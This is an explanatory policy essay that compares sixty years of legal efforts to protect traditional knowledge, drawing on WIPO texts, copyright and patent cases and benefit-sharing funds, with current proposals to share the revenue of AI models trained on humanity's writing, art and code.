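# Lessons from traditional knowledge protection for sharing the benefits of AI

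## Traditional knowledge, intellectual property and AI training data

Traditional knowledge is the know-how, practices and skills that a community develops and hands down, such as the medicinal use of a plant. Outsiders have long made money from such knowledge, and from the songs, designs and seeds that go with it, often without asking or paying the community. Governments have argued for about sixty years over how the law should respond, and have tried new rights, permits, contracts, levies and common funds. AI companies now earn revenue from models trained on the writing, images, music and code of a large part of humanity. Some politicians, scholars and companies think that part of that money should go to the people who made the material. The dispute over traditional knowledge has left a long record of governments attempting that kind of repayment.

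### Knowledge, expressions and genetic resources

Much of the argument has taken place at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and trademarks. Its member states have never agreed on definitions, so WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2020) offers working descriptions. It describes traditional knowledge as knowledge that passes from generation to generation and belongs to the way of life of an indigenous or local community, which acts as its guardian. For example, the San of southern Africa have traditional knowledge of hoodia, a succulent plant they use to stave off hunger while hunting.

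Traditional cultural expressions are the forms in which a community's culture appears, such as songs, stories, dances, designs and ceremonies. One example is a woven rug whose pattern depicts part of an old story. Older texts use the term "folklore," which some communities dislike for its connotations.

Genetic resources are plant, animal or microbial material of actual or potential value. The hoodia plant is a genetic resource, and what the San know about it is traditional knowledge. Researchers often use the two together, because knowing how a community uses a plant helps them find the active compound. Once a laboratory has sequenced the plant's DNA and put the data in a database, a company can work from the data without needing the plant itself. Negotiators call such data digital sequence information.

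Traditional cultural expressions don't have to be old. A rug finished last year is still traditional if it carries the marks of a tradition that a living community practices. WIPO's *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2024), a staff study first drafted in 2008 and later updated, adds that the weaver holds such a design under custodianship, which is the authority and duty to look after cultural material for a community without owning it as private property. Several communities, sometimes in different countries, may share the same song or pattern, and then it is unclear who speaks for it.

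### Where copyright stops

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and perform a work, which means the author can forbid others from doing so. Going by the obstacles that WIPO lists, a village would probably lose if it asked a court to stop a record label from using a lullaby that the villagers have sung for longer than anyone remembers.

A court hearing a copyright claim over a traditional lullaby would first look for an author, because copyright belongs to identifiable people and usually lasts for a set number of years after their deaths. Generations of singers shaped the lullaby, and nobody wrote down their names.

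The song must also be original. Courts require only some intellectual effort and no copying from someone else's work. But a faithful rendering of an inherited song is a copy, so the villagers' own version of the lullaby is unlikely to qualify, even though its fidelity is what makes it valuable to them.

Some countries, mostly those with common-law systems, also require a work to exist in a fixed form, such as a score or a recording. Copyright in those countries therefore does not cover body painting, sand carving or songs that exist only in performance. International copyright law has no such requirement.

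Copyright also expires. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets a minimum term of fifty years after the author's death, and some countries allow seventy. If the last person who contributed to the lullaby died in 1900, both terms ended long ago and the song is in the public domain, the material that intellectual property law leaves free for anyone to use.

In 1967 the members of the Berne Convention tried to fix part of this by adding Article 15(4), which lets a government appoint an authority to defend unpublished works by unknown authors. Most national laws have never adopted it, and only India has notified WIPO of such an authority. Even where adopted, the article would do little for the village. Protection can end fifty years after the song lawfully reaches the public, and a country may refuse to protect the song at all if its author can be presumed to have been dead for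 fifty years. The community would also have no role of its own, since the authority acts for a hypothetical author.

Outsiders do better under the same rules. A musician who arranges the lullaby gets copyright in whatever the arrangement adds, and a producer who records the villagers gets rights in the recording. *The Cannibalization of Culture*, Dugeri's article on African music and generative AI, describes how Laura Boulton collected ceremonial songs around the world between the 1920s and the late 1960s, building up about thirty thousand recordings. She licensed them to commercial labels until 1986, and the labels sold copies without the necessary assignments or licenses from the singers.

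Copyright gives communities some protection. Courts in Australia and China have protected new works that living artists based on inherited designs, but those rulings cover only what the artist added. Others can still copy the underlying design and the style, and the style is often what imitators want.

### Where patents stop

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for fifteen to twenty years and only in the country that granted it. To get one, an applicant must name an inventor and show that the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use. A plant as it grows in the wild cannot qualify because nobody invented it, but an invention that someone develops from the plant can.

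The novelty requirement is the main obstacle to patenting traditional knowledge. According to WIPO's *Glossary of Key Terms Related to Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2026), an invention is new only if it is absent from the prior art, which is roughly everything known before the application. European patent law includes in the prior art anything made public in writing, by word of mouth or through use. Healers who have openly used a remedy for three centuries would therefore fail the novelty test if they tried to patent it, and they could not name an inventor either.

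Someone outside a community may still obtain a patent on its traditional knowledge. The regulations under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants file for many countries at once, define prior art as written disclosure. Examiners anywhere can reject an application only on evidence they can find, and knowledge passed on by word of mouth leaves little evidence.

United States Patent 5,401,504 is the standard example of a patent granted on traditional knowledge. Its main claim covered healing a wound by giving the patient turmeric powder. The applicants acknowledged that traditional medicine already used turmeric for sprains and inflammation, but the examiner, on the information then available, judged its use on wounds to be new and granted the patent. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research challenged it with further documents, including ancient Sanskrit texts, and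 the patent office cancelled it. India has since built a searchable database of traditional medical knowledge for patent examiners. WIPO calls this defensive protection, which keeps outsiders from acquiring rights over the knowledge, whereas positive protection gives rights to its holders. The turmeric case shows the limit of defensive protection, because cancelling the patent returned the use to the public domain, where anyone may sell turmeric for healing wounds without owing Indian healers anything.

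### Why communities call it appropriation

In copyright law, the "public domain" is the material that copyright doesn't protect. Many communities reject the label, partly because of its history. European colonizers held that indigenous peoples were "uncivilized" and could not own property as settlers did, so their land and knowledge were open to whoever "discovered" them. *Traditional Knowledge and the Commons* (2018) traces the present assumption that traditional knowledge is free by default to that doctrine, even though its publisher, Creative Commons, exists to promote the free sharing of knowledge. It defines appropriation as taking something a community values and making money from it. Dugeri adopts a narrower definition, in which a member of a dominant culture takes an expression out of its context without permission, credit or payment, and in a way that harms the people who hold it.

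Dugeri's leading example is the song *Mbube*, which the Zulu musician Solomon Linda recorded in Johannesburg in 1939. The American group The Weavers turned it into "Wimoweh," and the Tokens then had a major hit with "The Lion Sleeps Tonight." Linda received two dollars for the rights. The story illustrates unequal bargaining power well, but it is a poor example of the gap in copyright, because Linda was a known author and the law covered his recorded song from the start. A reform that dealt only with works without a known author would not have helped him.

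Money is only part of the grievance. *Back to the Future or Knowledge Reborn* (Stuhldreier and Fredriksson, 2026), a study of AI and lost knowledge, stresses that indigenous communities mainly want self-determination and the survival of their knowledge, and that private property in knowledge is foreign to many of them. In the Australian case *Foster v Mountford* (1976), a community that had told an anthropologist in confidence about sacred sites and objects sued to stop the anthropologist's book, not to obtain royalties, and won for breach of confidence. A breach of confidence claim would fail for a song the public has already heard.

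Negotiators call the answers to these complaints prior informed consent and benefit-sharing. Prior informed consent, an idea they borrowed from medical ethics, is permission the holder gives before use, knowing what the use will be. Benefit-sharing is the duty or practice of returning part of the gains from a resource, in money or otherwise, to those it came from. Some participants in WIPO's talks oppose going far in this direction. They fear that exclusive control over traditional cultures would stifle innovation and shrink the public domain, and they doubt that anyone could run such a system in practice.

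### Sixty years of forums

After decolonization, African states had no copyright laws in force, according to *Traditional Cultural Expressions and International Intellectual Property Law*. Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Senegal and Kenya were among the countries that included folklore in their copyright statutes between 1967 and 1975. In its commentary on the 1982 model provisions, WIPO objected to the general practice of profiting from folklore outside its home community without compensation. Genetic resources became a concern later, in environmental and agricultural diplomacy, so the list below covers WIPO, the biodiversity convention and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

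- 1967: The members of the Berne Convention add Article 15(4), on unpublished works by unknown authors.
- 1976: The Tunis Model Law on Copyright offers developing countries a template statute that protects folklore without a time limit.
- 1982: UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and WIPO publish Model Provisions, a template for national laws against the illicit exploitation of folklore.
- 1992: The Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources and ties access to prior informed consent and fair benefit-sharing.
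- 2000: WIPO's General Assembly sets up the IGC, its committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore, whose session of March 2026 still reached no consensus on draft texts, as Third World Network (2026) reported.
- 2001: FAO members adopt the Plant Treaty, which places listed food crops in a common pool with a shared fund.
- 2010: The Nagoya Protocol spells out the benefit-sharing duties of the biodiversity convention and extends them to traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources.
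- May 2024: WIPO's members adopt a treaty on disclosing the origin of genetic resources in patent applications, which four states had joined by July 2026 out of the fifteen it needs to take effect, by the count in ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026).
- February 2025: The Cali Fund opens under the biodiversity convention, to take contributions from companies that use digital sequence information.

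### How a generative model learns from many works

A generative model produces new text, images, music or code after its developer has trained it on existing examples, called training data. Much of this data comes from the open web, where automated programs copy pages in bulk. These pages are publicly available but not necessarily in the public domain. A news article that anyone can read, for example, is usually still under copyright. According to Dugeri, OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Google reportedly trained MusicLM, which turns written descriptions into music, on five million audio clips totaling 280,000 hours.

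For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then sets the model a single task, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The model does this with a formula that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

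Suppose that a text reads "the healer boiled the" and the next word is "bark," to which the model gives a probability of 0.02. The training software scores the guess by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Here the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, and a perfect guess would score zero. Calculus shows which way each weight would have to move to bring the loss down, and the software moves all of them a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In its simplest form, the result after N steps is

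final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η is the size of the step and each g is the slope of the loss on one batch of text. Developers use more elaborate versions of the rule, but the structure is the same. Image and music generators have different tasks, such as removing noise that the developer has added to a picture, and they learn by the same kind of repeated adjustment.

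The formula shows why credit is hard to assign. A lullaby in the training data slightly shifts the same weights that millions of other works also shift, so the finished model has no separate entry for it that someone could look up. Nor can anyone simply subtract its effect, because each g depends on the weights at that step, which are the result of all the earlier texts. Changing one early document would slightly change every later step.

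When a user asks for a new lullaby, the model uses its weights to calculate probabilities for the first token, software picks one, and the process repeats for each following token until the song is complete. Existing lullabies shaped those probabilities, but so did hymns, nursery books, forum posts and much prose unrelated to children or sleep. The output therefore usually has no single source.

Some outputs can be traced to particular sources. A model sometimes reproduces a passage almost word for word, most often one that occurred many times in its training data, and Dugeri cites research documenting such copying. Many AI products also search the web before they answer, and the operator can then record which pages the system used. Ordinary outputs are harder to trace because they resemble many works without copying any of them.

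At an event in Geneva in September 2026, the law professor Margo Bagley observed that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs from traditional medicine but also make the contributions of knowledge holders harder to trace (WHO, 2026). The challenge to the turmeric patent succeeded because the challengers could show the examiner a text. By contrast, a chemist who gets a promising lead from an AI model may never learn that it drew on a healer's remedy.

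### The parallel, and the decisions that follow

With both traditional knowledge and AI training data, many people made the material, nobody can claim to be the sole author of the result, and outsiders sell products that depend on it. The comparison is imperfect, and the most obvious difference is when the link to the author is lost. The lullaby's authors were already unknown before any outsider arrived, whereas a newspaper article has a byline and a copyright when it enters the training data and loses its link to the writer during training.

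People who want to return part of AI-generated value, meaning the revenue, profit and company value that come from AI models and their outputs, face decisions that negotiators on traditional knowledge have been facing since the 1960s. They come in roughly this order:

1. Is there a claim at all, and what justifies it?
2. What legal form should the claim take? It could be an exclusive right, or a liability rule, under which anyone may use the material but must pay a set compensation. It could also be a paying public domain, in which use is free of permission but a fee is due, usually to a state or cultural fund.
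3. Who is owed a share, when the makers are numerous, scattered or dead?
4. Must users ask first, and can the makers refuse or set limits?
5. How can anyone find out what a user took?
6. Which event makes a payment due: access to the material, a patent, a sale, or simply earning revenue above some level?
7. What makes users pay when they would rather not?
8. How much do they owe?
9. Where does the money go? Each payment can follow its source back to particular people, or it can enter a multilateral fund, a common pot from which many beneficiaries draw without anyone matching payments to sources.

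## Does the comparison hold, and what would justify a claim

In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote in The New York Times that AI is "built on our collective intelligence," meaning the books, songs, journalism, code and conversations of many generations. His article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, cited a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity." Sanders concluded that some of the world's richest people had in effect stolen the work of millions, and proposed that the public take an ownership stake in the largest AI companies.

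More than 1,000 people, including the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Vernon Smith, have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity. They call AI's gains "a rightful inheritance" and want a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Two advocacy groups, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, make a narrower demand in their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), sent to a UN expert body on the right to development. They want AI companies to share revenue with the particular communities whose data trained the models.

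Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would pay Americans, everyone alive, or certain communities, depending on the reason for paying. There are four such reasons. People may deserve a reward for what they contributed, or a company may owe restitution for something it took wrongly. The use may also harm a culture, whoever profits, or degrade a shared resource that somebody has to maintain. Legal scholars debated all four for traditional knowledge well before anyone raised them for AI.

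### Reward for contribution

The fullest statement of the doubts is *The Uneasy Case for Intellectual Property Rights in Traditional Knowledge* (2009), by Munzer and Raustiala, two law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles. They examined nine standard arguments for property to see whether any would justify strong rights in traditional knowledge. By strong rights they meant a package that includes control over outsiders' use, a right to compensation and, above all, permanent protection, which advocates nearly always ask for.

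The most intuitive of the nine is that people deserve the fruits of their labor. Munzer and Raustiala accept that groups, like individuals, can deserve things, but say the reward must be proportional to the work. Their example is a 300-year-old tribal dance. Its creators may have deserved rights in it, but they are long dead, and Munzer and Raustiala find it hard to see why remote descendants should deserve rights in a dance they did not create.

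Families do inherit farms, but Munzer and Raustiala answer that labor alone doesn't justify that either. They argue that the case for inheritance rests on other things, such as the usefulness of a working market in land. They concede that their objection is weaker if a people is one group that persists through time, held together by descent and a continuous culture, because the group that made the dance then still exists. But copyright expires so that others can build on old work, and a long-lived group would still have to explain why its dance should be exempt. Members of the present generation who have changed the dance could claim only their changes.

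That last step undervalues the work of living people. A community that teaches a dance to its children, corrects their mistakes and performs it every year is working, even if it adds nothing new. If the dance has no written score, it survives only because of that work. The work gives living people a claim, though more plausibly to support for the tradition than to a permanent monopoly on it.

Many contributors to AI training data are alive and named on their work, so long-dead creators are less of a problem. The requirement of proportion is a bigger one. If a company set aside $1 billion a year and divided it by the word among the writers of a ten-trillion-word training set, each word would earn a hundredth of a cent. A novelist with a million words in the set would get $100 a year, somebody with 10,000 words of forum posts would get a dollar, and a farmer who had never written anything online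 would get nothing. Rewarding people for their contributions is therefore a poor argument for the equal payment to everyone that the signers of the AI Pledge want.

The total could still be large. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astrophysicist Williams (2026) cites research finding that training data would be the most expensive part of building a major model if developers had to pay people to write it. Williams infers that the data accounts for most of a model's value and that the work done inside AI companies is incidental. The research does not establish this, because the cost of rewriting the web measures what it would take to replace the text. The same text was online for years before there were models that could use it to answer questions. A model's value comes from text, engineering and computing power together, and no calculation of cost settles how to split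 it.

Much of what models learn, such as grammar, proverbs and arithmetic, is also older than anyone alive and belongs to no living person. If Starbucks owed Italians a royalty for espresso, Munzer and Raustiala ask, would Italian Americans get a share, how many generations would the payments last, and what would be owed to the Africans or Arabs who probably drank coffee first?

Some people conclude that because nobody owns inherited culture, anybody may use it and keep the proceeds. Sanders concludes instead that the proceeds belong to all, and compares human knowledge to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. Munzer and Raustiala note the difference between an open-access resource, which nobody manages and anyone may take from, and common property, which has members who manage it together and can keep others out. The Norwegian state controlled its oil and could charge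 for it, whereas most inherited culture has been open access. Sanders therefore assumes the common ownership that the comparison needs to establish.

The Pledge has a similar gap between its statement that everyone made AI possible and its conclusion that "we all deserve a share of what it makes possible." Munzer and Raustiala quote the legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who in the 1930s mocked the reasoning that whoever creates a thing of value must own it, since the value often exists only because the law grants protection. The signers also argue that a basic income was a good idea before AI. This argument rests on need and fairness, which Munzer and Raustiala deliberately left out of their article as a separate subject. It may well be a good argument, but it would be equally good if a company had paid for all of its training data.

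Another reply is that contributors are already rewarded because they can use the product. Williams compares AI companies to fertilizer companies, which help their customers grow more, and notes that AI is now adding to the shared stock of mathematical results. Williams largely dismisses the comparison because the companies work for profit and scholars mostly don't, but users can gain even when a company works for profit. A better answer is that users and contributors are different sets of people. IT for Change and its partner object that companies often restrict access for the communities that supplied the data, and they ask for free or preferential access as well as a share of revenue. Benefits to users reduce what is owed for contribution, but they don't cancel it for people who are shut out.

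### Correction of wrongful taking

Lawyers call it unjust enrichment when one party gains at another's expense and it would be unfair to keep the gain without paying. It is hard to show that outsiders gained at the San's expense by learning that hoodia suppresses hunger, because the San still knew as much about the plant as before. Economists call such knowledge nonrival because one person's use leaves just as much for others. Munzer and Raustiala therefore think it is a mistake to speak of "dispossession," a word that fits the land and gold that colonizers took.

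They still think the argument has some force when an outsider patents something based on traditional knowledge and shares none of the income. They call a royalty for such cases "straightforward" in principle and "diabolically difficult" in practice, since the San, the Damara, the Nama and the chemists who isolated the active ingredient would all have a claim to a share. Their main objection is that the law often lets people profit from one another's ideas. Someone who sees a successful café may open a similar one down the street and owes its owner nothing, because the public benefits more from competition than it would from the royalty. Even if the imitator morally ought to pay, it doesn't follow that the law should require it.

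Hardly anyone now accepts the old arguments against indigenous ownership of land, and Munzer and Raustiala admit that some readers will think they are making the same mistake about knowledge. They stand by their view until someone works out the analogy between land and knowledge in detail.

Two other law professors, Chander and Sunder (2004), had already looked at who profits from a shared resource. *The Romance of the Public Domain* starts from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's parable of herders who ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many cattle, and points out that the herders with the most cattle gained the most while the pasture lasted. Chander and Sunder use "romance of the commons" to mean the belief that a resource legally open to all will benefit all equally. They agree that information doesn't run out. But a village healer and a drug company are equally free to use a remedy in the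 public domain, and only the company can pay for clinical trials.

The law then makes the inequality worse. The 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, obliged countries to protect the kinds of information that the West produces, from films to new drugs, but left traditional knowledge and genetic resources free for anyone to use. A company could thus use a traditional remedy without paying for it and own the rights to a drug based on it. Chander and Sunder favor what they call "limited commons property," in which a group shares a resource among its members and sets terms for outsiders, though they don't want to restrict access to everything.

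This argument carries over to AI better than anything else in the older debate. Anyone may read a public web page, but very few organizations can afford to train a leading model on billions of them. The legal asymmetry carries over too. An article in the online magazine Bot Populi observes that AI companies protect their datasets, model designs and training methods as trade secrets, while they treat other people's work as raw material. Chander and Sunder give a reason to change the rules, which could be done through a levy or a tax. But their argument doesn't identify any particular person a company has wronged, so it does little to help someone who wants to sue.

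Sanders's word "stolen" requires a wrong of that kind, and much AI training may be lawful. Williams expects that US courts may treat a good deal of it as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but replies that what is legal can still be unjust. The article compares AI to the enclosure movement, in which English landowners between about 1600 and 1800 turned common fields into private property, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather firewood. Williams recognizes that the comparison is weak in one respect, because villagers could no longer use an enclosed field, whereas Wikipedia is still there after a model has learned from it. The remaining charge is that companies took the material without consent, at enormous scale, for private gain. People also learn from books without asking the author, so this argument depends mostly on scale, and Williams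 doesn't explain at what point learning from others becomes wrong.

The case is much stronger where a company broke a promise, a license or the law. Many programmers release their code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and modify it on condition that whatever they build from it carries the same license. These programmers shared their work expecting others to do the same. If a model reproduces such code in a closed product, they can point to a condition that somebody ignored. The legal protection for authors works similarly. Williams estimates that only a few billion dollars are on their way to the people who made the training material, most of it from a settlement of about $1.5 billion in a case that authors brought against Anthropic over books. Such claims compensate particular people for particular acts and provide nothing to the rest of humanity.

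### Protection from cultural harm

Some uses would be wrong even if the user paid. The hip-hop duo OutKast's performance at the 2004 Grammy Awards included the Navajo "Beauty Way" song, which is sacred. Copyright law treats the song as public domain, and Navajo courts had no jurisdiction over the performers. *In Defense of Property* (Carpenter, Katyal and Riley, 2009) uses the case to argue that property law should protect things that make a people what it is.

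Carpenter and colleagues build on the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who argued that some belongings, such as a wedding ring, are so much a part of their owner that money cannot replace them. They extend the idea from persons to peoples, and call the result "peoplehood." They also defend what they call stewardship, much like the custodianship that a weaver has over an inherited design. The Hopi believe that a spiritual covenant obliges them to look after the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona, although the US Forest Service manages the land. Company directors similarly have duties toward a business that belongs to others.

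Opponents of Carpenter and colleagues mostly worried that legal protection would freeze culture. The anthropologist Michael Brown feared that law would force something fluid into fixed categories, and the law professor Naomi Mezey held that property is too fixed to suit culture. Carpenter and colleagues reply that these critics assume property must mean sole ownership. They say Indigenous groups that hold medicinal knowledge usually want a part in decisions about its use and a share of the profits, and that the law can provide both without letting these groups exclude everyone else. They also think some claims should fail. When Aboriginal leaders went to court to stop Australia from putting the kangaroo and the emu on its coat of arms, Carpenter and colleagues side against the leaders because they had no part in creating the design.

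Munzer and Raustiala read a draft of Carpenter and colleagues' paper and were unconvinced. They asked whether, if a people can appoint itself steward of its culture, Jewish people could do so for klezmer, or African Americans for jazz. If they could, much of intellectual property law would have to change, and if they couldn't, there would have to be a reason why only indigenous peoples qualify. Carpenter and colleagues offer a reasonable one, which is that conquest stripped tribes of the land and legal authority that other groups use to protect their cultures. They are less clear about which songs and designs are important enough to a people to qualify for protection.

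The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Munzer and Raustiala accept that a community might be justified in controlling whether its knowledge becomes public and in stopping others from crediting it to someone else. Carpenter, Katyal and Riley, in a later reply to Brown, described their thesis as a "legitimate interest" in exercising a duty of care. Neither position would support a perpetual right to forbid all use.

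AI produces new cases of this harm. According to IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated pictures of Maasai men wearing a neck bracelet that traditionally only women wear, and Māori people have complained of images that show their culture from a colonial perspective. Correcting such errors with more and better training data would mean collecting still more from the communities concerned. More than 90 percent of the world's languages have little data available for training, and a Bot Populi article warns that companies will fill the gap by scraping material from communities without giving them a say in its use, which it calls "extractive inclusion." A royalty would do little about this lack of control. Movements for indigenous data sovereignty ask for authority over how others collect, store and reuse cultural material.

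This argument is much harder to make on behalf of everyone, because the Navajo can object to what outsiders do with a Navajo song, but nobody is an outsider to humanity. Bot Populi predicts a general harm, in which people come to rely on AI writing and the range of human expression narrows, but gives no measurements. It also reports that concept artists in the games industry have lost commissions to image generators. That serious injury justifies helping those artists, whether or not anyone else receives a dividend.

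### Upkeep of a shared resource

A rug pattern remains usable after a factory copies it, but the weavers may give up. Carpenter and colleagues report that some Navajo weavers say mass-market "Navajo-style" rugs have pushed many traditional artisans out of business or into poverty. If the weavers stop, photographs of the pattern will survive, but nobody will be left to teach the craft. Medicinal knowledge also becomes useless once the forest that supplies the plants is gone.

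A payment for upkeep avoids the problem of dead ancestors because it goes to the people doing the upkeep now. It can also avoid the problem of tracing. Munzer and Raustiala, who doubt most other schemes, point to the Plant Treaty's common fund as a way to benefit traditional farmers without working out what each community is owed, though they reserve judgment on how well it will work.

The web resembles the weavers' craft in this respect. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), by a group that the European Commission's research center brought together, collects the evidence. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where people could not easily use ChatGPT. This comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from other trends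 in programming. Six months after ChatGPT came out, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to those sites. A chatbot may well have answered the missing questions, but it did so in private, so other programmers and future models cannot learn from the exchanges.

Noroozian and colleagues also describe financial costs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that automated programs accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, and that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. The foundation wrote, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." Website owners have begun to block crawlers, but the tools they use also keep out researchers and public archives.

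AI also takes up volunteers' time. Williams describes a flood of poor AI-generated contributions to open-source software, scientific archives and Wikipedia, which now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models. Noroozian and colleagues expect AI to help somewhat, because it can translate collections and improve their catalogs. It is still uncertain whether the gains outweigh the losses, and the answer may differ between projects.

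For humanity's data this is the soundest of the four grounds. It doesn't depend on the data having been stolen or having an owner, and it holds even though copying leaves the original intact. The companies also have a reason to agree, since they need new human writing and their models may get worse if they train on too much machine-made text. But this ground would justify the smallest payments of the four. Bandwidth, moderation and recruiting contributors cost far less than the sums Sanders has in mind, and the money would go to the people who run and write for the shared resources. Payment would also be hard to arrange because, as Noroozian and colleagues note, no single body owns these resources and could accept the money for all of them.

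### Traditional knowledge inside the training data

Some training data needs no analogy because it is itself traditional knowledge or comes from genetic resources in a community's care. Thomas's *Large Looting Models* describes AI systems that learn from DNA and protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text. One of them, Evo 2, learned from 9.3 trillion units of DNA from more than 100,000 species and can propose new sequences for a laboratory to build. Thomas argues that the samples came from communities, farmers and patients whom the developers never asked. That cannot be true of every sequence in a public database, but where it is true, the dispute is the old one about biological resources, with AI developers as the new users. Governments have recognized this by listing AI companies among the businesses that should contribute to the Cali Fund.

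The same goes for words, pictures and recordings. Scraped archives contain songs, rituals and healing practices that a community never agreed to publish. If a model learns from them, the community can make all the same arguments it would make against a record label or a drug company, without having to show that humanity as a whole has a claim.

The table compares a community's traditional knowledge with the rest of the training data.

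| Point of comparison | A community's traditional knowledge | Humanity's training data | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Many people over generations, mostly unnamed | Millions of people, many with names on their work | Largely. Both are collective, but living writers can often prove authorship |
| Effect of copying | The knowledge remains, but cheap imitations can drive out practitioners | The text remains, but people contribute less and hosts pay more | Yes |
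| Who profits from open access | Companies with laboratories and patents | Companies with money and computing power | Yes |
| Who claims | A known community, sometimes with disputed borders | Potentially everyone, including people who contributed nothing | No |
| Way of life | A living custom with its own rules and teachers | Scattered posts, written for unrelated reasons | No, except for organized projects such as Wikipedia |
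| Secret or sacred material | Common, and disclosure can itself be the injury | Rare, since most people published on purpose | Only for private or restricted material |
| Link between source and product | Often traceable from one plant, remedy or song to one product | Statistical, with each work slightly affecting every output | Rarely |
| Legal position | Often in the public domain for want of an author or because of age | Often under copyright, though training on it may be lawful | In part. Both groups may have no legal remedy, for different reasons |

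## Choosing the legal form of the claim

Different reasons for paying suit different legal forms. A people whose ceremony is used in a pop video wants the power to refuse, which a royalty would not provide. Volunteers who maintain a shared resource want a steady income and may not care who uses it. The four main forms are the exclusive right, the liability rule, the paying public domain and the general tax.

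Suppose that a record label earns $1 million from a song based on a village's lullaby. An exclusive right requires the label to ask first, and the village can refuse or name its price. A liability rule lets the label use the lullaby without asking, but the label owes the village a rate set by law, so a 5 percent rate would bring in $50,000. A paying public domain also lets the label go ahead, but it pays a fee of perhaps 2 percent, or $20,000, to a state office or cultural fund that may have no connection to the village. Under a general tax, the label pays tax on its profits as every company does, and the government decides how to spend the money.

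| Form | Who must be identified | What the law blocks | What users pay | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right | The owner, and someone with authority to say yes | Any use without permission | Whatever the two sides agree | Nobody can find the owner, or too many owners must agree |
| Liability rule | The person to be paid, by the time payment is due | Nothing, if the user pays | A rate set by law or by a tribunal | The rate is wrong, or the holder objected to the use itself |
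| Paying public domain | Only the users | Nothing, if the user pays | A fee, often a share of receipts | The money goes to people other than the makers |
| General tax | Only the taxpayers | Nothing | A share of profit or revenue | The link to the makers disappears |

### What a property right requires

Advocates of traditional knowledge most often ask for an exclusive right. In *Traditional Knowledge and the Limits of Property*, Rose (2025), a retired Yale law professor, considers only whether property law could protect communities, not whether they deserve protection. Rose argues that property works only when people can tell what the thing is and who owns it, because one of its main functions is to let strangers trade.

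Land passes the first test easily because a buyer needs to know little more than its boundaries, and can then tear down the house or plant a garden without weakening the title. A design has no physical boundaries, so the law must describe its content, and that description limits how much the content can change. Batman's costume may vary over the years, for example, but he must remain recognizable as Batman. Diné (Navajo) weavers each work a little differently, and today's patterns differ from older ones. A legal definition precise enough for a court to apply might therefore exclude future rugs, while a looser one might stop other people from making anything similar.

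Ownership is harder still. Rose retells anthropologist Cori Hayden's account of biologists who went to rural Mexico to look for medicinal plants and planned to ask and pay the groups that had discovered each plant's uses. Campaigners, intellectuals and traditional healers accused them of biopiracy, and the project collapsed. Other researchers avoided the dispute by asking vendors in local markets what their plants were for, so no community got paid.

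Naming a group as the owner can create conflict within the group. In the Australian case *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles*, an artist's clan argued that it should have a say in a copyright dispute over one of his paintings because the painting depicted the clan's traditions. The artist agreed with his clan, but Rose points out that other artists might not, and could lose income and independence.

Rose still sees some use for property law. She sorts communities' complaints into three kinds, using the example of a plant that lowers blood pressure. A community may complain that a drug company took its remedy without paying, ruined the local trade with a cheaper product, or exposed a ritual secret. She thinks the law can do most about the ruined trade, because trademark law already deals with misleading competition. A community could certify its own products with a seal, much as rabbis certify kosher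 food. For ritual secrets, she mainly advises communities to keep them by turning away cameras and telling anthropologists nothing. Trade secret law protects businesses that want to sell something, and these communities don't want to sell their secrets.

Rose also sees a trade-off between money and meaning. A clan that licensed its war dance to carmakers would probably earn more than one that allowed only the national rugby team to perform it, but the dance would lose some of its meaning. New Zealand's 2014 statute on the haka "Ka Mate" gives the tribe a right to be credited but no power to forbid performances.

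A novelist's book passes both of Rose's tests, so an exclusive right over AI training can work for novelists, newspapers and record labels, who have lawyers and catalogs. It works badly for the rest of the web. A developer that needed permission from the author of every forum post would either leave the posts out or use them without permission. Property theorists call this an "anticommons," a resource with so many owners that nobody can use it. An exclusive right alone would probably send the money to large rights holders and leave out most of the people the signers of the AI Pledge have in mind.

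### The state as owner

When no owner can be identified, governments have often had a state office act in the owner's place. Article 15(4) of the Berne Convention lets a country designate an authority to act for an unknown author, but almost no country has done so.

UNESCO and WIPO prepared the draft of the Tunis Model Law of 1976 after a committee of African experts met in Abidjan in October 1973, according to WIPO's *Copyright* (1976). The final text gives a national authority the author's rights in works of national folklore, with no time limit, and lets it keep out copies made abroad without its permission. It also creates a paying public domain, under which anyone who uses public domain works for gain, including folklore, owes the authority a percentage of the receipts, set by each country. The authority must spend the money on institutions for authors and performers and on protecting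 and spreading national folklore. The communities that kept the folklore alive have no veto under this model and no claim to the fee.

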